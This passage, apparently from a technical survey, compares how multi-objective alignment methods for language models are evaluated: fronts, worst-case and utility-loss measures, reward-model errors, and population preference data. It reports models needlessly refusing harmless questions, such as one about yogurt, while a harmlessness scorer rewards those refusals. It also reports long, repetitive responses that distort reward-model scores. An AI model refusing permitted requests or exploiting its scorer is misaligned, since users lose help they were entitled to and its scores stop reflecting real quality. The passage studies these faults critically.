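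MAESTRO leads on all four measures, and does so again for humour and helpfulness on the same dataset. Its leads are large compared with the variation between seeds. On minimum scalarized return, for instance, it is 0.35 ahead of Bone Soups, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less. The same method can therefore rank first on both overall and worst-case measures.

The two measures agree less about the other methods. Panacea has the lowest mean inner product but the second-smallest preference gap. A gap can be small because the model ignores the weighting, or because it serves nobody very well. Panacea's highest weighted score is only 1.560, 0.85 below that of Bone Soups.

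The last column also shows that MAESTRO, despite its four wins, does not beat Bone Soups at every weighting. Bone Soups scores 2.410 at its best weighting, while MAESTRO averages no more than 1.921 at any weighting. A person with that weighting gets at least 0.49 less from MAESTRO. The weighting is probably at one end of the range. If so, the difference comes from a single reward model, and people comparing the two responses should choose the one from Bone Soups roughly 62% of the time.

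This may happen because both kinds of soup have a specialist model for each objective. Lee and colleagues also point out that the penalty for drifting from the starting model can restrain a shared model more than a specialist. A specialist trains on one objective at full weight, whereas the parts of a shared model that don't respond to the weighting train on each objective at about half weight, against the same penalty. MAESTRO's fronts improved when Lee and colleagues reduced the penalty, but those runs also allowed more total drift, so the cause isn't certain.

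### Four different winners on summaries

In the summarization task, the model condenses a Reddit post. The scorers for quality and faithfulness are hardly opposed here, since they ranked pairs of responses in the same order 44% of the time, which is close to chance.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum scalarized return | Preference gap | Highest weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
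| MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 | 1.871 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 | 2.256 | 2.072 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | 1.324 | 1.080 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 | 1.684 |
| Panacea | 0.790 | 0.670 | −0.618 | 3.139 | 2.521 |

A developer would choose a different method under each measure: MAESTRO under hypervolume, Panacea under mean inner product, Bone Soups under minimum scalarized return, and Rewards-in-Context under preference gap.

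Panacea is the most extreme case. It has the best average of the five methods, but also the lowest minimum, the widest gap and the smallest hypervolume. Its lead on the average comes from one very well-served weighting. Without each method's best-served weighting, Panacea averages 0.48 over the remaining ten and Bone Soups 0.50.

MAESTRO's first place on hypervolume means little here, because it leads Bone Soups by only 0.008 and its standard deviation across seeds is 0.111. It ranks fourth on minimum scalarized return, but it is only 0.008 behind third-placed Rewarded Soups, so the two are effectively tied. Panacea's last place is much more certain, because it scores more than 0.3 below the others with a standard deviation of 0.041.

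Lee and colleagues attribute the mixed results to how little the two objectives conflict. When the worst case hardly depends on the weighting, shifting the distribution can correct little. The scorers' arbitrary zero points also affect the minimum and the gap. A model that always averaged −0.3 on summary quality and 1.9 on faithfulness would have a minimum of −0.3 and a gap of 2.2, close to MAESTRO's figures, even if no user could have received a better summary.

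### What the results imply about utility loss

Maximum utility loss doesn't depend on the scorers' zero points. Lee and colleagues don't report it, but their averages are enough to calculate a lower limit on it.

At the weighting where another method scores highest, the method being assessed can't score above its own maximum, so it loses at least the difference between the two maxima. At the weighting where the assessed method scores lowest, the other method scores at least its own minimum, so the loss is at least the difference between the two minima. The larger difference is a lower limit on the assessed method's maximum loss relative to the other four methods.

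| Method | Harmlessness and helpfulness: loses at least | Summary quality and faithfulness: loses at least |
|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Bone Soups | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Rewarded Soups | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Panacea | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.74 | 1.44 |

The true losses may be larger, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It does show that Rewards-in-Context, which has the smallest preference gap on summaries, loses at least 1.44 at one weighting. Although the other measures don't suggest either result, Bone Soups could have a smaller maximum loss than MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, and Panacea could have the smallest maximum loss on summaries despite its poor minimum. Weighted scores at each of the eleven weightings would settle both questions.

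Lee and colleagues proposed MAESTRO, the method that did best, and some of their choices affect the methods they compared it with. They had to write their own version of Panacea because they found no code that ran in their setup, though they did tune its learning rate. They left out a step of Bone Soups because the published code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set. Bone Soups was also sensitive to how far its two mixtures were skewed, and its front collapsed at the value its developers recommended. Still, MAESTRO produced a better front than Bone Soups at each of three learning rates.

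The worst-case results also don't show how much the shifting distribution contributes, because the five methods differ in many ways. The comparison that changes only the distribution is presented as plotted fronts. On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's fronts matched or beat those of all three fixed distributions. This supports the approach but doesn't directly show that it raises the minimum score.

### Serving weights that nobody trained for

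An average over weights can also hide errors in a family of separately trained models. Tsoi and Dönmez used MODPO to train six Alpaca-7B models on PKU-SafeRLHF, with helpfulness weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2.

For the weights in between, Tsoi and Dönmez compared selecting the nearest trained model with merging the two neighbouring models, in equal parts because every target lies halfway between them. They also trained a model directly for each target as a baseline. A reward model scored helpfulness, and a cost model scored harm, with lower scores for safer responses. The gaps below are absolute differences from the directly trained model's average score.

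| Weight on helpfulness | Helpfulness gap, nearest | Helpfulness gap, merged | Cost gap, nearest | Cost gap, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.67 | 4.90 | 2.82 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 3.44 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.05 | 2.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 1.55 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 2.06 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| **Mean without 0.5** | **1.06** | **1.11** | **2.32** | **1.18** |

The means leave out 0.5 because a smaller family in the same study already included a model trained at that weight.

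The two methods have similar mean helpfulness gaps from direct training, 1.06 and 1.11, but selection's largest gap is at a weighting of 0.1 and merging's is at 0.9. Each is about twice the method's mean. The mean cost gap for selection is even less representative, because the gap is 4.90 at one end of the weighting range and 0.22 at the other.

Much of the error at 0.1 comes from an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Every target is equally close to two trained models, and Tsoi and Dönmez chose the one with the lower weight, so a request for 0.1 went to the model trained with no weight on helpfulness. If it had gone to the model at 0.2, the gaps would have been 1.21 and 0.43. But always choosing the higher weight would have raised the gaps at 0.9 to 3.73 and 1.23.

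A gap can also mean that the selected model serves the user better, because these results measure only how closely it matches the directly trained model. At a helpfulness weight of 0.9, the directly trained model scored 4.75 on helpfulness with a cost of 11.97, while the selected model scored 5.80 with a cost of 11.76. The selected model was more helpful and slightly safer, yet the table records the difference as an error. The same is true at 0.7. At 0.1, the selected model was less helpful than the directly trained one but much safer, which someone who puts 90% of the weight on harmlessness may well prefer.

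The results also cast doubt on using directly trained models as the standard. Zhou and colleagues designed MODPO to optimize the weighted objective exactly, so a model trained at 0.9 should suit that weight better than its neighbours do. But among the eleven models, helpfulness falls from 4.47 at a weight of 0.6 to 3.54 at 0.7, and from 5.80 at 0.8 to 4.75 at 0.9. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model with a single seed, so these drops may be due to chance in particular training runs. Their confidence intervals can't rule this out, because they reflect variation between prompts, not between runs.

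### Coverage collapse in control tasks

Changing the weightings used in training can also do serious harm. The evidence comes from reinforcement learning on simulated control tasks, mostly robots, not from language models. Many algorithms in this field store past experience and train on it repeatedly. Each stored step includes the weighting the agent was asked to follow. Hindsight relabeling replaces that weighting with one inferred from the rewards the agent obtained.

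Hindsight relabeling comes from tasks with goals. If a robot told to reach one place ends up in another, its attempt is still a valid example of how to reach the second place. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this reasoning doesn't apply to weightings. Suppose a hopping robot has to balance speed against energy and falls over after a few steps. No one would have chosen the ratio of speed to energy in those steps, but relabeling treats it as the trade-off the robot was asked to make.

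Bonin and colleagues tested four algorithms on nine tasks, usually with 16 seeds for each of the 36 combinations. They measured the effect of relabeling on final expected utility with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Relabeling harmed 19 combinations, had no clear effect on 16 and improved one. The effects ranged from −4.03 to +1.03. At −4, the typical relabeled run falls far below the normal range of runs without relabeling.

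Abandoned preference mass is the share of weightings for which the best available utility falls below 90% of what the same algorithm achieves without relabeling. It averaged 69% across the harmed combinations, so relabeling left most weightings clearly worse off. In one of the worst cases, with a hopping robot, all weightings were worse off, but the number of distinct trade-offs didn't reveal this because the robot still offered a variety of outcomes, all of them poor.

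Abandoned preference mass complements maximum utility loss because it measures how many weightings are badly served, not how badly the worst one is served. Bonin and colleagues calculate it from the same outcomes as expected utility, so it is not independent evidence of harm. It would also be hard to apply to language models, because "90% of the baseline" has no fixed meaning when a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

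The damage depended on how much of the experience Bonin and colleagues relabeled. In the hopping task, relabeling a quarter or half of the steps made no clear difference, while relabeling three quarters had an effect of −0.49 and relabeling all of them −3.48. Keeping a modest share of the original weightings was enough to prevent the collapse. They therefore tried labeling every step with a blend of 75% requested weighting and 25% achieved weighting. This repaired 16 of the 19 harmed combinations and reduced the average abandoned mass from 69% to 6%.

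This may explain why an earlier study found that relabeling helps. In *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Shianifar, Schukat and Mason (2026) kept the original weightings and added relabeled copies, which made up 30% to 70% of each training batch. Hypervolume rose in five of six tasks and expected utility in four. In the hopping task, with the same algorithm that relabeling badly harmed in Bonin and colleagues' study, expected utility rose from 2,371 to 2,943. The studies also differ in training length and in how they choose new weightings, so keeping the originals is a likely but unproven explanation.

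Shianifar and colleagues report no worst-case measure, so some weightings may have done worse even where the averages rose. Their overall measures also sometimes give different results. For a simulated running robot, relabeling reduced hypervolume by 31% but expected utility by only 1%, because the front extended further towards one extreme without relabeling.

MAESTRO and LambdaMix avoid this problem because they train on new responses generated for the requested weighting. The closest parallel among language models is Rewards-in-Context, which labels each training response with the scores it achieved. This resembles relabeling a goal more than relabeling a weighting, though, because a response that scores 2 on helpfulness is a true example of that score.

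## Checking the scores: other reward models, response length and refusals

A response that scores 2 on helpfulness may not actually be helpful. Hypervolume, expected utility and maximum utility loss are all calculated from reward-model scores, so any mistakes in the scores carry over to them. Testing on more prompts reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as a reward model scoring every refusal too high. To find systematic errors, researchers can score the same responses in another way, or alter how a model generates text and see whether the scores change.

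### The same responses under new reward models

Lee and colleagues rescored the responses that each method had already produced for harmlessness and helpfulness, this time with reward models not used in training. Because the responses were the same, any change in the results comes from the scorers. Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, still had the outermost front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context fell well inside the fronts of the methods that use reinforcement learning.

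Lee and colleagues attribute this to Rewards-in-Context's training on scored examples, which teaches it to reproduce whatever those reward models score highly. But the other methods were also trained against the same reward models, so exposure to them can't be the whole explanation. Rewards-in-Context also had the lowest hypervolume of five methods on BeaverTails under the original scorers, so the new scorers made an already weak result worse. The evidence is a plot without hypervolumes, so it shows which method leads but not by how much.

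Another test makes it less likely that MAESTRO learned only the quirks of its own scorers. Lee and colleagues took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, replaced harmlessness with humour in its prompt, and evaluated it without further training. It covered most of a front, and its range was four to five times that of the starting model with the same prompts. But one of the two scorers was unchanged, and the humour scorer rates brief, casual replies higher than long explanations. Refusals are also brief, so part of what carried over may be a tendency to vary response length.

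The choice of scorer can also determine whether there is a trade-off. MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries across all weightings only when Lee and colleagues replaced the original summary-quality scorer. The two quality scorers had seemed interchangeable because they agreed with the faithfulness scorer on almost the same share of response pairs, 43.6% and 43.8%.

### How useless refusals can extend a front

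On HH-RLHF, the new scorers revealed a fault in every method. With most of the weight on harmlessness, the models refused safe questions such as "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness model used in training gives these refusals positive scores, while the held-out one gives them negative scores.

An invented example shows what this does to a front. Suppose half the prompts are risky and half are innocent. At its "cautious" setting, a model refuses the risky prompts and answers the rest. At its "most cautious" setting, it refuses everything. An answer scores 0.9 on helpfulness and a refusal scores 0.1. Both harmlessness scorers give 1.0 for refusing a risky prompt. On innocent prompts, the training scorer gives 0.4 for an answer and 1.0 for a refusal, while the held-out scorer gives 1.0 for an answer and −0.5 for a refusal. The averages are below, with helpfulness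 first.

| Setting | Training scorer | Held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | (0.5, 0.7) | (0.5, 1.0) |
| Most cautious | (0.1, 1.0) | (0.1, 0.25) |

With the training scorer, the most cautious setting extends the front. It raises the hypervolume, measured from (−1, −1), from 2.55 to 2.88, and someone who cares only about harmlessness appears to lose nothing by using it. With the held-out scorer, the cautious setting dominates the most cautious one, which therefore adds nothing to the hypervolume. The most cautious setting refused a question about yogurt, and the refusal protected nobody. Someone who cares only about harmlessness gets a utility of 0.25 from it when the same model could have given them 1.0, a loss of 0.75.

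The real fronts changed in a similar way. Under the held-out scorers, the half of every HH-RLHF front that favours harmlessness got worse on both objectives. Comparing the methods under the original scorers would not have revealed this, because all the methods had the same fault.

A held-out scorer can also be wrong. The yogurt refusal is clearly useless, but when two scorers disagree about a question whose risk is debatable, we can't tell from that which one is wrong. Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the clean comparison because they consider its prompts harmful and refusal the correct response. That isn't true of every prompt, since the question about animals to hunt for fun also comes from BeaverTails.

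The original scorers also conflict as strongly on HH-RLHF as on BeaverTails, agreeing on about 26% of response pairs in each. If risky questions caused most of the conflict, the scorers should agree more often on HH-RLHF, which includes ordinary questions. The similar rates suggest that some of the measured trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the harmlessness scorer, which may mark down full answers even to innocent questions.

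### Asking a language model or a person

Tan and colleagues scored several methods with reward models and had the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 rate responses to 500 test prompts on a scale from 0 to 10. They used the HH-RLHF dataset and the same GPT-2 harmlessness model that rewarded the yogurt refusals. They set every method to an even weighting, except for the two models trained on a single objective.

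| Method (8B model) | Helpfulness, reward model | Harmlessness, reward model | Helpfulness, judge | Harmlessness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |
| Harmlessness only | −0.35 | 1.12 | 3.57 | 8.71 |
| Rewarded Soups | −0.68 | −0.09 | 4.03 | 8.33 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | 5.18 | 8.87 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.42 | −0.10 | 4.41 | 8.56 |
| Pareto-Lenient Consensus | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |

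(The original labels for the two single-objective models appear to be swapped, so the table identifies them by their scores.)

Pareto-Lenient Consensus has the best average of the two objectives whether the judge or the reward models do the scoring, which supports its first place. The judge and the reward models put 13 of the 15 pairs of methods in the same order for helpfulness, but only 9 of 15 for harmlessness, which is little better than chance. Some of the judge's harmlessness averages are close together, so noise may explain part of the disagreement.

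The disagreement matters most at the harmless end of the front. Moving from the helpfulness-only model to the harmlessness-only model lowers helpfulness by similar amounts on both sets of scores, 2.26 points with the reward models and 2.22 with the judge. But harmlessness rises by 2.35 points with the reward models and only 0.24 with the judge. By the reward models' scores, the harmlessness-only model is at one end of the front, but by the judge's scores it is worse than Pareto-Lenient Consensus on both objectives, so nobody would choose it. The same reversal occurs in a 1-billion-parameter version of the experiment.

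Needless refusals could explain this, since a judge may see no gain in safety when a model refuses an innocent question. The judge's scale may also leave too little room for higher scores, because every method already averages above 8 out of 10. Reading the refusals would help distinguish the two explanations.

Tan and colleagues give priority to the judge because they consider it more consistent with human judgment, but this comparison has no human ratings to confirm that. It also tests each steerable method at only one weighting, so it doesn't show whether changing the weighting has the intended effect. Luo and colleagues similarly used GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges in a test where all of a user's preferences had equal weight, then switched to reward models and a different dataset to test steering.

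Cheng and colleagues report that a user study and reward-model fronts both favour their method, UC-MOA, over the baselines. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, but people can prefer a method overall and still find its answers useless at one end of the range of weightings. Comparing people's ratings with the scores at each weighting would be a stronger test.

UC-MOA can also be fitted to a person who rates a few example responses. It searches a library of utility functions and picks the one whose outputs are closest to that person's ratings. But each utility function takes only the reward-model scores as input, so a useful answer and a useless refusal with the same scores get the same utility, even if the person rated one highly and the other poorly. The ratings can therefore correct the trade-off between objectives but not an error in the scores.

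### When long, repetitive answers look like a conflict

Tsoi and Dönmez tried to predict, before any steerable training, whether one model could improve on two objectives together. They used two measures, the conflict rate and a score correlation. The conflict rate is how often the ratings favour different responses for the two objectives. For the score correlation, the reference model, which is the starting point for steerable training, writes one response per prompt, and a reward model scores each response on both objectives. The correlation shows whether the two scores rise together. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that both objectives can improve.

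They then trained models with MODPO at five or six weights for each pair of objectives and scored the responses to 400 prompts with ArmoRM, a reward model that covers many objectives. People had rated the responses in one dataset, HelpSteer, and GPT-4 had rated those in the other, UltraFeedback.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Score correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
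|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 3% | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 7% | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20% | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer: brevity | 0.16 | 77% | 0 of 6 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18% | 0 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | 0 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | 0 of 5 |

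The measurements worked well for HelpSteer but failed for UltraFeedback, where high correlations led to no joint improvement. A developer who saw only the last column might conclude that honesty and helpfulness conflict, and give users a control for trading one off against the other.

The scores don't look like a trade-off, in which one should rise as the other falls. For honesty and for instruction-following, both scores fell below the reference model's at every weight. The responses also became extremely long. The reference model averaged 234 words per response, while one of the instruction-following models averaged 972, and 97% of that model's responses contained a repeated 4-gram (a run of four words or tokens).

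Tsoi and Dönmez therefore generated new responses from the same trained models, penalizing repetition and banning any repeated 4-gram. UltraFeedback responses became 59% shorter on average, and both objective scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. HelpSteer responses became 49% shorter, but no pair's average score moved by more than 0.036. The next table shows the UltraFeedback scores on the objective paired with helpfulness, and their range over the five weights.

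| Objective | Reference, original | Steered, original | Reference, controlled | Steered, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.532 | 0.392–0.424 | 0.535 | 0.548–0.553 |
| Instruction-following | 0.515 | 0.395–0.437 | 0.504 | 0.536–0.549 |
| Truthfulness | 0.602 | 0.419–0.507 | 0.595 | 0.543–0.574 |

With repetition control, every steered model also scored above the reference on helpfulness. For honesty and instruction-following, changing the decoding turned a loss on both objectives into a gain on both, although the gain in honesty was less than 0.02. Truthfulness remained below its reference, so repetition doesn't explain the whole failure.

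Tsoi and Dönmez caution that this does not isolate the cause. Generating new responses changes their length, repetition, wording and content together, and the same reward model scores both versions. The new responses may be better, or the reward model may just penalize repetition. They say that settling this would require an independent evaluator. They also note that a constant bias in the reward model would not affect which model scores higher, since it would shift the scores of the steered models and the reference equally. But a bias that depends on length is not constant when one model writes four times as much as the other.

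The training data may have encouraged the long answers. GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback rise with length more strongly than the human ratings in HelpSteer, which also rates verbosity separately. The maximum length of the training examples also affected the results. For HelpSteer correctness, both averages rose at all five weights with a limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, which kept only about a third of the response pairs, both rose at three of six weights.

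Response length also complicates an experiment on conflicting objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez trained the instruction-following scorer only on pairs where instruction-following conflicts with helpfulness. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the resulting model scored 0.511 on instruction-following, compared with 0.482 for a model whose scorer was trained on all the pairs. But its responses also averaged 212 words instead of 714, so the gain could come from the choice of pairs, the shorter responses or both.

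### Replacing reward models with rules

One response to unreliable scorers is to stop using them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) avoids learned preference models and language-model judges because their errors would add noise. Its helpfulness score for PKU-SafeRLHF is

min(number of words / 120, 1).

The paper supports scoring helpfulness by length with earlier research in which most of the reward gained by training for helpfulness came from longer responses. The cap at 120 words stops the score from rewarding endless text, but 120 words of nonsense still get a perfect 1, so the score can be wrong even though it has no noise. The rule also defines helpfulness entirely by length, whereas length is only a hidden influence on a reward model's score.

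The paper measures harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language. The model scored 0.999 out of 1 before training, because polite instructions for something dangerous contain none. That left only 0.001 to gain, so these scores could not show a useful trade-off between harmlessness and anything else, even one that users would notice.

### From 7B models to deployed assistants

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and small reward models. Lee et al. and Tan et al. both limited responses to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. This limit prevents the excessively long responses that Tsoi and Dönmez found when they allowed up to 2,560 tokens, but it also means the results may not hold for assistants that write long answers.

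Lee and colleagues could not get a spread-out front from MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B, even after four epochs of training. MO-ODPO's developers had reported one with a larger model, longer training and updates to all the parameters. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to their own setup and suggest that the spread depends mainly on how steerable the starting model already is. If so, current systems, which follow instructions much better than Llama-2-7B, may offer wider fronts than those in these experiments.

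Tan and colleagues chose to start with a base model because public chat models have already been trained for safety or helpfulness, which would confuse the comparison. A company adding a dial to its existing assistant would start with a model that has already had such training. That assistant might already refuse some innocent questions at every setting, and training the dial with a better harmlessness scorer would not necessarily stop those refusals.

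The exact numbers are therefore unlikely to carry over. A larger and more recent reward model may well give the yogurt refusal a low score. But the risk that a scorer rewards something users don't want does not depend on model size, and a more capable language model may find more ways to exploit the scorer.

A more direct check for a deployed assistant is to count two kinds of error at each setting: harmful answers to dangerous requests and refusals of harmless ones. The counts need separate sets of dangerous and harmless prompts, because an average over both would let correct refusals hide unnecessary ones. The tests should also use the same decoding settings and length limits that users get. If a more cautious setting refuses more harmless requests without giving fewer harmful answers, it is worse for everyone, even if it extends the front.

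## Data from people: actual weightings, groups and limits on steering

The eleven-point test counts every weighting equally, and even perfectly accurate scores would not show how many people want each trade-off. To judge how well a model serves a population, an evaluator has to find out which trade-offs people in that population want and decide how much weight to give those with unusual preferences.

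### What people say matters to them

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains survey answers from 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 8,011 of their conversations with 21 language models. Participants first rated how important various qualities of a language model were to them. They then picked their own topics, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". The data come from late 2023, so the comparisons between models are out of date, but people's priorities probably change more slowly.

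Participants rated importance with a slider that recorded a number from 0 to 100. They largely agreed that helpfulness, factuality and fluency were important, with mean ratings between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed much less about value alignment, which had a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

Vamplew and colleagues suggest using these ratings to build a personal utility function for each participant. The simplest way is to divide each rating by the person's total. Someone who rates both helpfulness and safety at 88 gets an even weighting, and would have to lower their safety rating to about 38 to get a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness. If most people rate both highly, this method puts them near the middle of the scale and hardly anyone at either end, though the eleven-point test includes both ends.

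But the slider doesn't measure how much of one quality a person would give up for the other. A person can rate both qualities at 90 and still prefer a much more helpful answer that is slightly riskier. A steerable model also applies its weights to reward-model scores, whose units the participants never saw. A more direct method would be to show people pairs of responses, one more helpful and the other safer, and find the weights that best predict their choices.

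The weightings implied by people's choices may well differ from those they give on a slider. After each conversation, participants rated how well their favourite model had done on each quality and how much that quality had influenced their choice. Both sets of ratings correlated only weakly with the importance ratings from the survey. Performance and influence ratings were closely related for helpfulness, factuality and fluency, but much less so for safety. Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that people may have overstated their concern for safety in the survey, or that their conversations may never have raised a safety problem. The first would justify a lower weight on safety, but the second gives no reason to change it.

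Refusals also lowered ratings. But the features of wording and format that Kirk and colleagues examined, including refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in scores, so the lower ratings are weak evidence of how anyone weighs helpfulness against harmlessness overall.

### Differences between groups

In PRISM, women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did, and participants from every region outside the US asked about abortion less often than US participants did. After accounting for the type of conversation, 11% of the regression coefficients linking identity to topic were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance.

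Groups also ranked the models differently. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are probably noise, since random samples of 100 people also gave quite different rankings of the top ten models.

No model suited everybody. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others drawn at random, well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred another model. The result supports offering more than one kind of response. It doesn't show that adjusting the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness would satisfy the people who chose another model, because they may have wanted a different tone or a shorter answer.

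Kirk and colleagues recruited PRISM's participants, all English speakers, through an online work platform, and the sample skews white, Western and educated. The UK and US samples are closer to their national populations, but they are matched on age, ethnicity and gender, not on politics or income. After correction for remaining imbalances, the UK sample had 243 people and the US sample had 230. A 10% minority in either sample would be about two dozen people, too few to estimate its average weighting precisely.

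### One model for a majority and a minority

Suppose a survey did produce reliable weightings, and found that 90% of people weight helpfulness at 0.7 and harmlessness at 0.3, while the other 10% care only about harmlessness. A company has to choose between the invented models A and B, and each person will get the chosen model's best outcome for their weighting.

| | Utility from A | Utility from B | Loss with A | Loss with B |
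|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (90%) | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Minority (10%) | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.835 | 0.721 | 0.030 | 0.144 |

On the eleven evenly spaced weightings, A's lead in mean utility was 0.023. On these people's actual weightings it is 0.114, because most of them want a trade-off that A handles well. B would have the higher mean only if the minority grew to about 35% of the population.

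But each member of the minority loses 0.30 under A, almost twice what each member of the majority loses under B. Whether that matters more than A's higher mean depends on the rule for combining people's results. The generalised Gini function can represent a range of such rules. When applied to losses instead of utilities, it gives the largest loss the most weight. The table represents the population as ten people, so there are ten weights, which always sum to one.

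| Rule | A | B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean loss | 0.030 | 0.144 | A |
| Gini loss, each weight half the one before | 0.150 | 0.160 | A |
| Gini loss, each weight a third of the one before | 0.200 | 0.160 | B |
| Largest loss | 0.30 | 0.16 | B |
| Lowest utility | 0.70 | 0.69 | A |

Equal weights give the mean loss, and putting all the weight on the worst-affected person gives the largest loss. B is better only when that person has more than about half the total weight.

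The last two rows are both worst-case rules but give different winners. The lowest utility, like minimum scalarized return, depends on the arbitrary zero of each reward model, so subtracting 0.5 from every harmlessness score would make B the winner.

Vamplew and colleagues also discuss the Nash welfare function, which multiplies the utilities of all n people and takes the nth root. Doubling one person's utilities doesn't change the ranking, so nobody gains influence by using a larger scale. A scores higher here, 0.834 to 0.716. The ranking still depends on where zero is set, and subtracting 0.69 from every harmlessness score would put B ahead. An extended form of the Gini function can give certain stakeholders priority, but someone has to decide which ones deserve it.

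More data would make the estimates of utilities and group sizes more accurate, but it would not settle which rule to use. Choosing by the mean would allow a severe loss for one person in a thousand in return for tiny gains for the rest. Choosing by the largest loss would favor B even if 999 people each lost 0.16 so that one person could avoid losing 0.30. Rejecting either result is a moral judgment, and evaluators should state which rule they use and report each group's losses.

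PRISM contains a real case in which a better average result left some people worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated a group of people choosing one model for everybody, then measured how well that model suited the US sample. Groups of 100 white participants tended to choose models that suited the whole sample better than those chosen by groups of 100 representative participants, but non-white participants were worse off under the white groups' choices.

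### Groups that do not fit on the scale

The minority in the example differs from the majority only in how it weighs helpfulness against harmlessness. Real groups may also disagree about what counts as harmful, and no choice of weights can represent that disagreement.

Suppose someone asks about abortion. One answer explains how to arrange one, and another urges the person to consider adoption. The two are equally helpful. Half the annotators rate the first answer 8 for harmlessness and the second 4, and the other half do the reverse. A reward model trained on all the ratings gives both answers 6, so they tie at every weighting. A person from either half who puts all the weight on harmlessness may get the answer they consider more harmful. The evaluation doesn't register this as a loss because it uses the same averaged score.

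PRISM suggests that such disagreement is common. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, and their preferences between responses differed even though the question was essentially the same. In the survey, some participants told models not to write harmful content, while others complained about censorship. The second group could be described as giving harmlessness a low weight, but some of them might say that they care about harm as much as anybody and disagree that the content is harmful.

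Averaging over prompts can also hide how poorly the model serves one group. Suppose a topic makes up 2% of all prompts but 20% of one group's prompts, and the model needlessly refuses to discuss it. If each refusal lowers utility by 0.5, the overall average falls by 0.01, while the group's falls by 0.10. Testing the model at more weightings on the same prompts would not reveal this difference, so the evaluator needs results by topic or a set of prompts from each group.

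Both problems call for separate data. Disagreements about harm call for a separate harmlessness model for each group, or at least separate ratings to check the shared one. Vamplew and colleagues warn that a single utility function meant to represent everybody may represent only average preferences. Separate models avoid this but add objectives, and most multi-objective algorithms work efficiently with only a few.

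### Training for the group with the lowest reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed how ordinary training can neglect a minority. They used film reviews to create two groups. The majority preferred positive text and hardly cared about length, while the minority preferred short text and was indifferent to sentiment. A language model trained with one reward model for both groups wrote very positive sentences that did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity.

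A single reward model learns the average of all annotators' choices. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a full answer to a cautious one 80% of the time, and the other 10% prefer the full answer 20% of the time. The reward model learns that the full answer is preferred 74% of the time, which is 6 percentage points from the majority's rate and 54 from the minority's.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this affects the language model too. Their alignment gap is a kind of utility loss, the difference for one group between a model trained on that group's own reward and the model trained on the average. Leaving out some technical conditions, they show that

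alignment gap ≥ c · ε(1 − η),

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and c depends on the training setup. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so at shares of 90% and 10% the guaranteed minimum gap is nine times as large for the minority. The result applies to a single model with no dial. A steerable model could serve these two groups well, since one wants all the weight on sentiment and the other all of it on brevity.

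Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, estimates which annotators belong together by alternating between assigning them to groups and refitting a reward model for each group. It then trains the language model to raise the expected reward of the group where it is lowest. This is the lowest-utility rule from the table, so the group it favours may not be the one with the most to gain.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF produces responses that score worse for the minority as the minority's share of the data shrinks. A likely reason is that the method has too few examples to learn what the minority wants, and giving a group priority in the objective doesn't help much if the reward model for that group is wrong.

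### Hypervolume for each cluster of users

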